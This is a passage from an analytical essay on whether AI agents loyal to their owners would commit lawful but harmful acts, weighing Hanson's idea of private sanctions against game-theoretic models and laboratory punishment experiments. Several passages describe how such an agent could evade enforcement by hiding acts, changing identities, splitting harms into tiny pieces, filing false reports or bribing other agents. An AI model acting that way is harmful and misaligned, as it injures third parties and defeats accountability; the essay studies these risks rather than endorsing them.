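| 0.1 | 99 | 990 | 4,950 | −3,960 |
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 5,050 | −4,050 |

Real opportunities won't be spread so evenly, but the pattern is useful. Hanson is right that any extra weight on Harriet lets some harmful acts through, but at *w* = 0.9 those acts make almost no difference to the total.

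The queue is a harder case for Russell. Harriet gains five turns and the shoppers lose five, so Robbie will jump the queue at any weight *w* below 1. The same is true of stealing cash if Robbie counts only the money. Hanson's examples are therefore well chosen. But if Robbie also counts the shoppers' annoyance, and their combined annoyance is as bad as losing one more turn, the harm is 6 and the gain is 5. Robbie will then wait its turn as long as *w* is at least 5/6, or about 0.83.

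The heart attack needs far less. With a life at stake, even a weight of 0.01 should make Robbie stop.

All this assumes that Robbie can measure the harm. It knows Harriet well but has to guess about strangers. If it underestimates their losses by half, a weight of 0.9 works like 0.45, and the range of harmful acts stretches from 10 to about 22. Small losses spread over thousands of people are especially easy to miss.

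Setting *w* to 1 would make Robbie work for everybody, so it would leave Harriet's dinner uncooked whenever a stranger needed help more. Few people would pay for that. A designer could apply equal weight only to harms that Robbie causes, and not to help that it fails to give, but then Robbie could again walk past the person having a heart attack.

Even that version would be too strict in other ways. If Harriet gets a job that another applicant wanted slightly more, the other applicant loses more than she gains, yet nearly everyone accepts this as fair competition. A single weight can't distinguish the harms people object to from the ones they accept, so Robbie needs to understand social norms.

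Weights can also work alongside sanctions from outside. If other people impose a sanction *s* on Harriet for the act, Robbie goes ahead only when *b* is greater than *w* × *h* + *s*. To stop every act that does more harm than good, *s* must be at least *b* × (1 − *w*). For a gain of 10, the sanction must be at least 10 for a loyal agent, whose weight is 0, but only 5 for an agent with a weight of 0.5 and 1 for an agent with a weight of 0.9. Hanson's watchful robots can therefore use mild sanctions if Robbie gives a high weight to harm to strangers.

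### Building restraint in or enforcing it from outside

Rohin Shah, a machine-learning researcher, and Cullen O'Keefe, first author of *Law-Following AI*, debated online whether developers should build legal compliance into agents at all. At the time, GPT-2, a 2019 language model, was still a natural example to cite.

Shah assumed that agents would reliably do what their owners wanted. The law could then hold owners responsible, as it does now, and the police and courts could have powerful AI too. Police could use it to examine an agent's actions and infer its motives better than human detectives could. Society could also give AI systems fewer rights than people and make them more transparent. Shah agreed that a guarantee of lawful behaviour would probably be better in principle, but he had no idea how to program one and thought enforcement would provide most of the benefit anyway.

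O'Keefe replied that an agent could probably hide its actions and motives better than a person could. An owner's best strategy would then be to supervise it as little as possible and tacitly let it break the law. Human employees have a reason to refuse because they are personally liable. He also pointed out that AI-equipped police would need software that could judge whether an agent's conduct was lawful. If such software existed, he suggested, it could be built into the agent. That would avoid an arms race between police and agents trying to evade detection, and it would give a clearer view of what the agent was trying to do.

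Shah accepted this on the condition that every agent had the software, because otherwise owners would choose agents without it. He imagined a chauffeur who refuses to exceed the speed limit in a country where the police only stop drivers going 10 mph over it. The employer fires the chauffeur and hires one who will speed.

Shah's doubts about programming are somewhat less convincing now that language models can read laws written in ordinary language, an ability the 2025 proposal relies on. His chauffeur example is still a serious problem. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that every built-in constraint makes an agent less useful for its owner's goals, and they expect substantial demand for henchmen if the law allows them. In the table above, Harriet would increase her gain from 110 to 1,000 by replacing an agent that gives others a weight of 0.9 with a loyal one. Even a considerate owner might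 feel pressure to switch if everyone else's agents kept cutting in front of hers.

Governments have ways to resist agents that would break the law for their owners. O'Keefe and colleagues, who call such agents henchmen, suggest making people liable for using them and letting victims cancel contracts that a henchman talked them into. Chips could be designed to run only certified agents. Government agents could also refuse to deal with any agent that cannot prove it follows the law, a form of exclusion much like the one Hanson has in mind.

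Most of these measures have no obvious counterpart for lawful acts. A legislature would find it awkward to ban an agent for doing what its owner may lawfully do in person. Shah's AI-equipped police could not help, because pushing into a queue is not an offence. Developers can still choose to make their agents considerate, and their choices will affect many owners because a few companies dominate large-scale AI development. But if Harriet can buy a pushier agent elsewhere, only the people she deals with and their agents could pressure her not to.

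## Models of norm enforcement and what AI changes in them

Economists, anthropologists and computer scientists have modelled how people's reactions to one another keep order without police or courts. They mostly meant to describe villagers, traders and hunter-gatherers. But many of their models assume that everyone pursues only their own payoff, and this assumption fits an AI agent loyal to its owner better than it fits a villager.

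### When private sanctions deter

Suppose a violation is worth *b* to the owner and *n* other parties could witness it. Each of them notices with probability *q*. A share *e* of those who notice sanction the owner, and each sanction reduces her payoff by *s*. She loses *n* × *q* × *e* × *s* on average, and a loyal agent will not commit the violation if that is more than *b*.

The numbers below are invented. Robbie can gain Harriet 2 by a breach that 20 people or agents might notice.

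| Situation | *q* | *e* | *s* | Expected sanction | Does cheating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People without agents | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Agents notice more, but respond no more often | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.8 | Yes |
| Agents notice more, and half of them respond | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | 9 | No |
| The same, but Robbie hides | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| The same, but Robbie changes identity | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.8 | Yes |
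| The same, but Robbie does both | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Yes |

For Hanson, easy detection alone is not enough to deter cheating. Tripling the chance that a witness notices triples the expected sanction, but cheating still brings a net gain as long as only one witness in ten acts on it.

Because the quantities multiply, Robbie can keep the expected sanction small by pushing only one of them close to zero. Changing identity works especially well here because, with *s* at 0.2, even perfect detection would raise the expected sanction only to 2, which equals Harriet's gain.

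In practice, the harm each additional sanction does depends on how many came before it. A twentieth glare adds hardly any hurt to the first nineteen. Exclusion works the opposite way. Harriet can easily go elsewhere if one of twenty florists refuses to serve her, but she can't buy flowers if all twenty do.

### Why anyone would sanction

The share of people who respond is the hardest quantity to explain. A shopper who tells Robbie to go to the back of the queue risks an argument. If Robbie goes, everyone who was behind it moves up a place, including those who said nothing. Each shopper therefore does best when somebody else speaks up. This is the second-order free riding that Hanson's reply has to overcome.

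Henrich and Boyd (2001) explain why punishment stays rare. If punishers privately gain more than they lose by punishing, their numbers may grow at first, but only to a modest level, because people who cooperate and never punish enjoy the same orderly group while giving up less.

Yet people do punish cheats they will never meet again, in laboratories and outside them. In *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003) tried to explain how this could have evolved in large groups. Once punishment works, punishers lose little by it, because they seldom have anyone to punish. A modest advantage for groups with many punishers can then outweigh that loss.

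AI agents have no such history. Owners buy them, and an owner choosing between two otherwise identical agents has a small reason to prefer the one that never spends her time or goodwill on strangers' grievances. But if one developer's model runs half the agents in a city, its decision about whether the model objects to queue-jumping changes how half the agents that witness it respond. The developer might build in a little enforcement that no single owner would choose, if it made its customers better off as a group.

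Another solution is to punish people who fail to punish. In 1986, the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran computer simulations in which players could penalise anyone who had seen a cheat and done nothing, and this established a norm against cheating. But penalising bystanders also takes effort that people would rather leave to others, so the same problem arises again. AI agents might reduce that effort by refusing to do business with anyone who still deals with a known cheat, provided they can see who does.

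Punishment is a dangerous tool because it can enforce harmful norms too. If people punish both violators and those who let violators off, everyone does best to comply, whatever the norm requires. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson made this point in their 1992 article, *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*. A shopkeeper who would gladly serve customers of every race may stop when his neighbours boycott anyone who does. Landlords' agents could keep rents high in the same way, by cutting off any landlord who undercuts the rest.

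### Punishing only in numbers

Most earlier models had punishers act alone, whereas people in small societies usually gossip first and then punish together. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, model this. Groups of 18 people form at random, and each member can give up some payoff to signal a willingness to punish. Members then decide whether to contribute to a common good. Those who signalled punish non-contributors only if enough others signalled too. Otherwise, they don't punish and lose only the payoff they gave up to signal.

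Punishers lose much less when they act together. In the model's main case, each punisher loses a fixed amount divided by the square of the number of punishers. If one person acting alone would lose 100, ten people would lose 1 each, or 10 in total. This seems realistic for a fight, where a badly outnumbered target can hardly hit back, but less so for a boycott, where each boycotter gives up a separate deal.

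When group members are unrelated and cooperation produces twice what the cooperator gives up, punishers die out if they are willing to act with fewer than three others. If they act only with at least three others, they can survive alongside people who never punish, but only if they are fairly common to begin with. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles assume that group members are somewhat related, as hunter-gatherers often are, which allows punishers to spread from small numbers.

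Free riding persists in the model. A punisher does better than a non-punisher only in groups with exactly as many punishers as the threshold requires. If there is one fewer, nobody punishes and the signals have no effect. Any one punisher in a group with one more than the threshold could have refrained from punishing and enjoyed the same cooperation.

Agents could exploit this. Within a second, the agents of the five shoppers behind Robbie could each promise to complain to the manager if the other four do the same. If the plan needs all five, no agent can free-ride without losing the benefit for its owner. But needing all five also makes the plan fragile, because Robbie has to bribe only one of them to stop it.

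### Reputation among strangers

In a large town, the victim of a cheat may never meet the cheat again and so can't retaliate. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that other people's reactions can deter cheating instead, even when each person knows only their own experience.

The proof uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating whatever the other does, though both do better if neither cheats. Everyone cooperates until a partner cheats them, and from then on they cheat everyone they meet. Their victims do the same, so the cheating spreads until it reaches the person who started it. A patient player will therefore avoid starting it.

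Second-order free riding does not arise here, because the sanction is to cheat, which is profitable anyway. Loyal agents would therefore take part, but their cheating would destroy the norm it was meant to enforce.

In *Cooperation in Large Societies*, Wolitzky (2022) considers such results too optimistic. He and Takuo Sugaya added to such models a small chance that any given player is a committed cheat who never cooperates. In a large anonymous population, cooperation then disappears almost completely, however patient everyone else is. If one person in a thousand is a committed cheat, a city of a million already has about a thousand of them. One more would not noticeably change how anyone else behaves, so a person who starts cheating has nothing to fear.

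Recognising people helps enforce norms mainly when the same people meet often, because they can then retaliate directly against each other. Each meeting reveals only how one partner behaved on one occasion, so keeping track of a million people takes about a million meetings, and a punishment that far away deters nobody. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's *Sustaining Cooperation* accordingly associates the threat of exclusion with small groups, where members can observe one another accurately.

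Wolitzky and Sugaya found that cooperation in large groups becomes possible again if partners can tell each other what they think of everybody else before they deal, because information then spreads fast enough. No human could recite opinions about a million people, but an agent could send them as a file before every transaction. This is probably the best theoretical support for Hanson's reply, though he doesn't make the argument himself. It shows only that cooperation could last among such agents, because the same model also allows many worse outcomes.

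Gossip can hurt a trader only while they keep the same name, and on most online marketplaces a trader with bad ratings can leave and return under a new one. A bad reputation therefore can't leave them worse off than a newcomer. Suppose a new identity costs Harriet 1. However many witnesses Robbie has, she can lose no more than 1 through her reputation, so she still gains from a breach worth 2.

Wolitzky describes one remedy, which is to make newcomers trade on poor terms at first. This makes it costly to start again, but honest newcomers get the poor terms too. Vouching might be fairer. Wolitzky reports a study of informal lending in two shantytowns in Lima, which modelled how mutual friends can secure a loan. If the borrower doesn't repay, the friendships along the chain between borrower and lender break, so the chain can support a loan no larger than the value of its weakest friendship.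 An unknown agent could likewise get normal terms if somebody with more to lose vouched for it. But a rich person who needed nobody's friendship would be hard to deter this way.

Norm enforcement also depends on witnesses reporting what they saw. On eBay in 2006 and 2007, sellers often rated buyers shortly after the buyers had rated them, especially when both ratings were negative, so a cheated buyer had good reason to keep quiet. In 2008, eBay changed the system so that only sellers received ratings, probably because of this retaliation.

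### Agreeing on what counts as a breach

Gossip achieves little if people disagree about what counts as cheating. In *What is Law?*, Hadfield and Weingast (2012) model two buyers who deal with the same seller. The seller loses enough business to deter him from cheating only if both buyers boycott him, so each must be willing to boycott him even when he has cheated only the other. But neither can tell what the other regards as cheating, because that depends on the other's business and how she interprets the deal.

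Their solution is an institution that publicly classifies conduct as wrongful or not but cannot enforce its judgments. Their examples include village elders, a merchants' guild and rabbinical teachings. When the seller wrongs one buyer, the other buyer joins a boycott to show that she still finds the classification worth upholding. If she stays out, the seller and the first buyer will conclude that she has given up on it, and she will lose its protection too.

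Suppose, with invented numbers, that boycotting the seller for a month loses her 3, and that his tricks otherwise lose her 1 a month. If the institution recognises half of what she considers cheating, upholding it saves her 0.5 a month, so she recovers the loss from the boycott after six months. If it recognises hardly any of her complaints, she will not boycott him.

The argument assumes that the boycott fails if any one buyer doesn't join. In a market with a million buyers, one buyer's absence makes no difference, so second-order free riding returns.

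Loyal agents would need a public classification of what breaks a norm even more than people do, because each agent would otherwise decide doubtful cases in its owner's favour. It is unclear, for example, whether joining a friend near the front of a queue or holding a place for someone who is parking the car counts as queue-jumping. A written list of queuing norms would have loopholes, as statutes do, so elders who rule on new cases as they arise would probably do better.

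People also have to know whether anyone still enforces the norms. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, suggest that apparently pointless rules help them find out. They call a rule "silly" if breaking it does not directly harm anyone else, as with a dress code. Their main example is the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil, whose men make arrows between 1.4 and 1.7 metres long, use only dark feathers, and keep the arrows warm in smoke. One man makes his 2.3 metres long with bright feathers. The others mock him, and he doesn't socialise with the village.

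In the model, each encounter involves a possible victim and a bystander. Some group members always punish violations when they are bystanders, and others never do. A would-be violator obeys only when the bystander is a punisher. Belonging to the group is worthwhile only if more than half of its members are punishers, and members have to estimate that share from the encounters they see. Silly rules give them more encounters to learn from, with nothing important at stake.

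Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in simulated groups of 100. When members knew roughly how many punishers there were, silly rules only lowered their payoffs and made groups more likely to collapse. The researchers then made members unsure of the share of punishers, while keeping it at 60%. When signalling reduced payoffs only slightly and silly rules covered nine encounters in ten, about three-quarters of the groups lasted 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members. Groups with fewer silly rules either collapsed or lost most of their members before stabilising. When the share of punishers fell to 40%, groups with many silly rules broke up faster, which benefited members because they were now better off leaving.

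The model explains how people might learn that others will punish, but not why anyone does, since it assumes that some members always will. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask what would happen if large numbers of artificial agents, such as self-driving cars, ignored silly rules. A loyal agent would presumably skip any courtesy that its owner didn't care about, and would never object when others skipped it. Shoppers who no longer saw anyone object to small lapses might wrongly conclude that nobody would object to big ones. Agents could publish records of their sanctions, and other agents could learn far more from these than from a dress code, but people in a queue would not see them.

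### What a loyal agent would do about a cheat

For loyal agents, these models only partly fill the gap in Hanson's reply. An owner may gain from her agent's help with enforcement if the agent belongs to a small group that needs every member, or if its failure to act would damage her reputation. Neither condition is likely to hold among strangers at a checkout.

Refusing to deal with a known cheat is more promising, because it can benefit the person who refuses. Suppose a florist gains 1 from an honest deal with Harriet and loses 3 from a dishonest one. If he estimates from her record that there is a 40% chance she will cheat, his expected gain is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so his agent turns her away purely to protect him. Checking her record takes almost no effort if agents share information. If every florist's agent makes the same calculation, they will all refuse her without anyone organising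 a boycott.

But at a 10% chance of trouble, the florist can expect 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, and his agent will take the order. The break-even point is 25%. An agent that decides this way treats the queue-jumping only as evidence of how Harriet might treat the florist, and doesn't punish her for what Robbie did to the shoppers. If Robbie jumps every queue but always pays its bills, the florist will be happy to serve it.

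How much a breach reveals depends on how agents differ. If some agents are considerate and others are loyal to indifferent owners, pushing in shows which kind Robbie is, and a florist should be wary of an agent that would cheat him whenever that benefited its owner. If everybody's agent is known to be loyal, the florist learns only that Harriet doesn't mind annoying strangers. He would be better off asking everyone, including her, to pay in advance.

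Payment could supply the missing motive. In a passage Hanson quotes in *Russell's Human Compatible*, Russell says society may have to compensate Harriet if it wants Robbie to help other people. A supermarket could apply this idea to enforcement by giving a small discount to any customer whose agent reports a queue-jumper. It would then have to deal with agents that made false reports to get the discount.

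### What AI changes in each quantity

AI agents make it easier to watch for norm violations, especially when they pool what they see. One cancelled table looks normal to a restaurant, but if the agents of five restaurants compared bookings, they would find the same diner in all five. However, there may be fewer witnesses, because two programs that deal with each other through an interface have no bystanders, unlike shoppers in a supermarket queue.

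AI agents could make evidence of bad behavior more or less reliable. A witness with a log that nobody can alter has less to fear from a denial, and third parties can act on the log without having been there. But agents also make it easy to fabricate a convincing record, and the badly behaved agents that Ye and Steinhardt simulated already filed false reports. More capable agents will therefore help honest witnesses only where records are hard to forge.

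Identifying an agent's owner depends more on rules than on capability. An agent could open a thousand accounts in an afternoon, each with a clean record, so sanctions against any one account would barely affect its owner. A marketplace could restore most of the sanctions' effect by tying every agent to a verified owner or requiring a deposit from new ones. Marketplaces can do this today, but they also want new customers, and people have legitimate reasons for not wanting every purchase linked to their name.

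Of the parts of norm enforcement, AI probably improves coordination the most. Agents can share reputations, count how many others are willing to act, and promise to act if others do, all faster than human bystanders could. But they can help landlords fix rents just as easily as they can help shoppers defend a queue. People could also have their agents vouch for friends who don't deserve it.

AI makes retaliation easier for both sides. An agent doesn't get embarrassed or fear a shouting match, so it may object where its owner would have looked away, but its owner can still suffer for it. Robbie could answer every bad review of Harriet with a bad review of the reviewer. If it always did so, most loyal agents would decide that honesty wasn't worth the harm to their owners. Anonymous reports would protect honest reviewers, but also liars.

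AI also makes harmful acts easier to hide. Robbie chooses when and where to act, while the watchers have to cover everything. Robbie could also split one large gain into a thousand small ones. If each act costs a different stranger a penny, nobody will spend two pence to object, even if they all notice. Pooling their records would reveal the pattern, but only if someone cared enough to look for it. An old or cheap agent might never detect what a better one was doing.

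### Bargaining, and the effort that used to protect norms

Agents might avoid some of these conflicts by paying each other. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining took no time, effort or money and everyone's rights were clear, people would settle such disputes through private deals. People don't usually bargain over places in a queue because bargaining would take longer than waiting. In 2025, Séb Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, and Peyman Shahidi and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, argued that AI agents will make private bargaining quick and inexpensive.

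Suppose going first is worth 3 to Harriet, and each of the five shoppers ahead of her would let her through for 0.4. Robbie could pay them 2 in total, and everyone would be better off. But Robbie can also push in without paying. A loyal agent will pay only if pushing in would bring Harriet sanctions worth more than 2, so enforcement is still needed even when bargaining is easy. If the shoppers can't enforce their places, they may pay Robbie to stay where it is, and other agents will learn to threaten to push in for money.

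Bargaining works much better in the heart attack case, where norm enforcement seemed weak. The man on the pavement can't negotiate, but his agent could detect the emergency from his pulse and offer a reward to anyone who stopped to help. Robbie would then put down the ice cream even if Harriet didn't care whether the man lived. But Robbie would also try to get as much as the man's agent was willing to pay, which most people would find repulsive.

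*Levels of Friction*, a 2025 essay by Zvi Mowshowitz, describes norms that relied on the effort it took to break them. For job applications, the gain in the deterrence formula is the benefit of applying minus the effort. A long-shot application might be worth 2 to an applicant, but if it takes an evening that she values at 10, she loses 8 by sending it. A norm against applying for jobs one hardly wants has therefore never needed much enforcement. If an agent writes the application and reduces the effort to 0.01, she gains 1.99 by sending it and has reason to send five hundred.

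Private sanctions are poorly suited to this. Each employer sees only one polite application, and the harm falls on other applicants, whose letters nobody has time to read. There may be no norm against it, since hardly anybody used to send so many applications. Employers could share records of who applies where, but they would probably find it simpler to make applying harder again by charging a fee or asking people to apply in person. That would deter someone from sending five hundred applications, but it would also deter some people who badly want the job and can't afford the fee or the train fare.

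## Laboratory experiments on punishment among people

Models of norm enforcement often assume that someone will accept a loss to punish a cheat. For more than two decades, economists have tested this by giving people real money and letting them spend some of it to reduce one another's earnings.

Laboratory experiments on punishment usually use the public goods game. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports a version played by 1,120 students in 16 cities. Four anonymous players receive 20 tokens each and decide at the same time how many to keep and how many to put into a shared project. Each token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to every player, including those who put in nothing. A contributed token therefore earns the group 1.6 tokens but returns only 0.4 to its contributor.

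Free riding, which here means keeping one's tokens while still taking a share of the project's returns, breaks no rule of the game. If the other three players contribute everything, a player who contributes nothing instead of everything gains 12 tokens, and the others lose 24 in total. This is a small-scale example of a lawful but harmful act, except that everyone can see it.

### One round in numbers

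Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla each contribute 20 tokens and Dan keeps his. The project holds 60 tokens and pays everyone 24, so Dan finishes with 44 and the others with 24 each.

The version with punishment adds a second stage, in which the players see what everyone contributed and can buy deduction points against each other. Each point costs the buyer 1 token and takes 3 from the target. If Anna, Ben and Carla each buy 3 points against Dan, he loses 27 tokens.

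| What happens | Anna, Ben and Carla (each) | Dan | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody contributes | 32 | 32 | 128 |
| Dan keeps his tokens | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| Dan keeps his tokens and the others punish him | 21 | 17 | 80 |
| Nobody contributes | 20 | 20 | 80 |

The punishment destroys all 36 tokens the project earned, so it is worthwhile only if it changes what Dan does later. If he contributes 20 tokens in every later round, the group earns 12 more per round than it did while he was free riding, and recovers the loss after three rounds.

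A purely selfish player would never punish, as Nikiforakis and Normann (2005) explain in *A Comparative Statics Analysis of Punishment in Public-Good Experiments*. Punishment in the last round cannot improve anyone's later behaviour, so no selfish player would pay for it, and players who expect no punishment keep their tokens. Since punishing in the second-last round cannot change what happens in the last, players have no reason to punish then either, and the same reasoning runs back to the first round. People play quite differently, but a loyal agent whose owner cared only about tokens would presumably play like the selfish player, unless it could commit itself in advance to punishing.

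### Why people punish strangers

Fehr and Gächter (2002), in *Altruistic punishment in humans*, had groups play six rounds without punishment and six with it. Sigmund (2007) reports in a review that contributions fell when players could not punish and rose quickly when they could. This also happened when the experimenters formed new groups between rounds and players knew that they would never meet again. If a player then paid to punish someone, only that person's future partners would benefit. A selfish player would leave the punishing to somebody else, but many people paid to punish anyway.

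Herrmann and colleagues think such punishment probably comes from anger at unfairness and at feeling exploited. A loyal agent feels no anger, but it serves its owner's preferences, which may include a wish to see cheats punished. If Carla would gladly give up a token to punish Dan, her agent should do it for her. Such preferences could give Hanson's watchful robots a motive to punish that concern for their owners' money would not.

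People get angry about what they see, so if Carla's agent handles the whole transaction and she never hears about Dan, she has no anger for the agent to act on. The agent would have to guess how she would have felt, or ask her, and most owners would soon get tired of being asked.

Most of the robots in Hanson's reply would also be onlookers rather than victims. Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher tested onlookers in *Third-party punishment and social norms* (2004). One player could share money with another who had none, and a third, whose earnings the sharing did not affect, could pay to reduce the first player's earnings. Almost two-thirds of the onlookers punished players who shared too little, and they punished more heavily the less the player had shared. But in further experiments, victims of the selfish act punished it much more strongly than onlookers did.

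For *Costly punishment across human societies* (2006), Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran the onlooker game in 15 very different populations. In all of them, some people paid to punish unequal sharing, and more did so when the sharing was more unequal. The amount of punishment varied a great deal, and populations that punished more also tended to share more. Third-party punishment is therefore widespread, but nobody could have predicted its strength in one population from its strength in another. Developers who trained agents to respond as people do would have to choose which population the agents should imitate.

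### What a sanction costs

AI agents would probably most directly change the time and effort it takes to sanction a violator. An agent needs only a few seconds to document a bad deal and write a complaint, which may take a person half an hour, and the complaint does the same damage to the violator.

In the example above, Dan gains 12 tokens by free riding, so the others must take more than 12 from him to make it unprofitable. They must spend 13 tokens to do this if each token spent takes 1 from Dan, but only 4 tokens if each takes 4.

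Nikiforakis and Normann varied this ratio. They recruited 120 people at Royal Holloway, near London, and put them in fixed groups of four for ten rounds. Six groups played without punishment, and six groups played at each of four ratios.

| Tokens taken per token spent | Average contribution (out of 20) | Average earnings per round | Points bought over ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 4.7 | 22.8 | none |
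| 1 | 8.1 | 22.3 | 300 |
| 2 | 11.8 | 23.9 | 256 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 26.2 | 202 |
| 4 | 17.0 | 28.1 | 102 |

Contributions rose with each increase in the ratio. Earnings did not rise at first, because at a ratio of 1 punishment cost the players more than they gained from cooperating. Only ratios of 3 and 4 produced a statistically clear improvement over no punishment. Players with the most powerful sanctions also bought the fewest punishment points, because most of their group members soon gave them no reason to punish. In the last two rounds, players contributed nothing in 79% of decisions in the game without punishment, compared with 6% at a ratio of 4.

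These results seem to support Hanson strongly. An agent that cut the effort of complaining to a quarter would move its owner from the second row of the table to the last, and agents could cut it by far more. But the experiment removed most of what makes punishment hard. Every player saw exactly what the others had contributed. Nobody learned who had punished them, and the players got new identifying numbers each round, so Dan could not take revenge on Anna in particular. Other experiments that included these difficulties had much worse results.

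### When people punish cooperators

In the 16-city experiment, each token spent on punishment took 3 from its target, a ratio that had worked well at Royal Holloway. Herrmann and colleagues found that people in every city punished free riders to a broadly similar extent. They also found antisocial punishment, which they defined as punishing someone who had contributed at least as much as the punisher. There was very little of it in some cities, but in others people punished generous players as harshly as free riders.

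The cities in this table show the range.

| City | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities and made no statistically clear difference in the other five. Players contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment (a rank correlation of −0.90, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering). Antisocial punishment may lower contributions because it takes away low contributors' reason to give more. If Dan expects to lose tokens whether he contributes or not, he may as well keep his 20.

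Revenge explains part of the antisocial punishment. In the pooled data from the 16 cities, people who had lost tokens to punishment in one round did more antisocial punishment in the next. They did not know who had punished them, but they had reason to suspect the high contributors. Herrmann and colleagues suggest other motives, including dislike of do-gooders who make everybody else look bad, and a wish to end up with more than others. Spending 1 token to take 3 from somebody gains the spender 2 tokens relative to the target, whatever the target has done.

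That last motive would suit a loyal agent well. If two florists compete for the same customers, one florist's agent could file many petty complaints about the other. If filing cost almost nothing, it would do so even when the rival was honest. Cheaper sanctions therefore help both the shopper who objects to a queue-jumper and the trader who wants to hurt a competitor.

Antisocial punishment was more severe in countries with a weak rule of law, and in those where people more readily excused tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that informal sanctions probably complement good courts and police rather than replace them. The evidence is a correlation across 16 groups of students, so it cannot establish that good courts cause people to punish fairly. If the conclusion is right, it limits how far Hanson's mechanism can replace the law, because the mechanism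 would work worst where the law is weakest.

### When the target hits back

In *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008), players could punish those who had punished them. Cooperators became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups that could not punish. In the 2004 working paper, Nikiforakis reports that contributions declined both in groups that stayed together and in groups of strangers, and that players wasted money on confrontations.

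Retaliation lowers the ratio of the punished player's loss to the punisher's. Suppose Anna spends 1 token to take 3 from Dan, and Dan then spends 1 token to take 3 from Anna. Each has now lost 4 tokens, so the ratio has fallen from 3:1 to 1:1. At that ratio, the players at Royal Holloway earned slightly less than they would have without any punishment.

Some people may punish cooperators because they expect to be punished themselves. When Nicklisch and Wolff (2011) let players punish in many successive stages, they found no evidence that anyone in the first stage punished people who had contributed more than they had. They infer that most of this antisocial punishment in the usual one-stage game is "pre-emptive retaliation" by players who expect punishment and will have no later chance to retaliate.

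Anonymity would protect Anna from revenge, but it would also protect the florist who attacks a rival. A marketplace could hide the punisher's name from the target and show it to an independent reviewer, but somebody would have to pay the reviewer.

### When people punish on bad information

Two experiments in which players sometimes received wrong information suggest why better monitoring would matter so much. In *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt*, Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni (2010) put 192 people in Bonn into groups of four. Some groups saw accurate figures for one another's contributions. In other groups, each figure had either a 90% or a 50% chance of being right, depending on the group, and wrong figures were random numbers. The players knew these odds.

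Players kept punishing even when half the figures were false, although a sensible player who knew this would hardly ever punish. The evidence suggests that they punished more often as the figures got worse, though more mildly each time. Groups did about as well as groups without punishment when one figure in ten was wrong, but worse when half were wrong, although they could have avoided this by not punishing. Grechenig and colleagues recommend a high standard of proof where information is poor, even if that means allowing no sanctions at all.

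Ambrus and Greiner (2011), in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, studied much longer games and stronger sanctions. They put 339 students at the University of New South Wales into groups of three for 50 rounds. A player contributed either all 20 tokens or none, and a full contribution gave every group member 10 tokens. In half the versions, a public record showed each choice correctly. In the other half, a contributor had a 10% chance of appearing on the record as a non-contributor, but the record always showed non-contributors correctly.

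| Sanction available | Contribution, accurate records | Earnings, accurate records | Contribution, faulty records | Earnings, faulty records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 22.8 | 4.0 | 22.0 |
| 1 token takes 3 | 12.4 | 23.7 | 9.6 | 19.1 |
| 1 token takes 6 | 17.6 | 25.5 | 16.0 | 23.5 |

Players did worst with ordinary sanctions and faulty records (middle row), earning 19.1 tokens a round, less than the 20 they would have had if nobody had ever contributed or punished. The drop from 22.0 is statistically significant in a regression, but not in a simpler comparison of groups. Players also kept punishing throughout the 50 rounds instead of easing off once they had learned to cooperate. Very strong sanctions raised contributions enough to make up for the damage, but players still earned only about what they would have with no sanctions.

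Errors do more harm as behaviour improves, because real violations become rarer while false records do not. When players contributed 48% of the time (middle row), about one accusation in twelve was false. At 80% (bottom row), the share rises to nearly three in ten. If everyone contributes, every accusation is false. An enforcement system that had almost eliminated queue-jumping would therefore make many of its accusations against people who waited their turn, unless its error rate also fell.

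People also react badly to unfair treatment. Contributors who lost tokens to punishment were less likely to contribute in the next round. The effect persisted but was weaker if they had received a false record, perhaps because they could see how the mistake had happened.

Loyal agents might cope better than people with the same faulty records. Suppose that all three players contribute and that every record of non-contribution, true or false, leads the other two to spend 4 tokens between them to take 12 from the accused. Dan would gain 10 by keeping his tokens but then lose 12 for certain, whereas he would lose only 1.2 on average if he contributed, so a calculating agent would contribute. False accusations would cost each player an average of 1.6 tokens a round, including spending on punishment, leaving each with 28.4, far more than the students earned. Most of the loss in the experiment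 came from how people behaved when records were unreliable, and a fixed, predictable sanction would avoid much of it. But this assumes that agents always pay their share of the cost of punishment, which a loyal agent would prefer not to do.

Agents could correct many independent errors by comparing what they observed, but not errors they all share. In the Bonn experiment, each player received a separate figure, so one might see the truth while another saw a random number. The players couldn't compare figures. If they could have, at least two of the three observers would have had the right figure 97% of the time when each one was 90% reliable, and two wrong figures would seldom have matched. Agents could make this comparison instantly. In the New South Wales experiment, everybody saw the same faulty record, so comparing would not have helped. If a thousand agents all read the same camera feed,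 or all run on a model that makes the same mistake, their agreement adds nothing to the evidence, though it may look overwhelming to an owner trying to clear her name.

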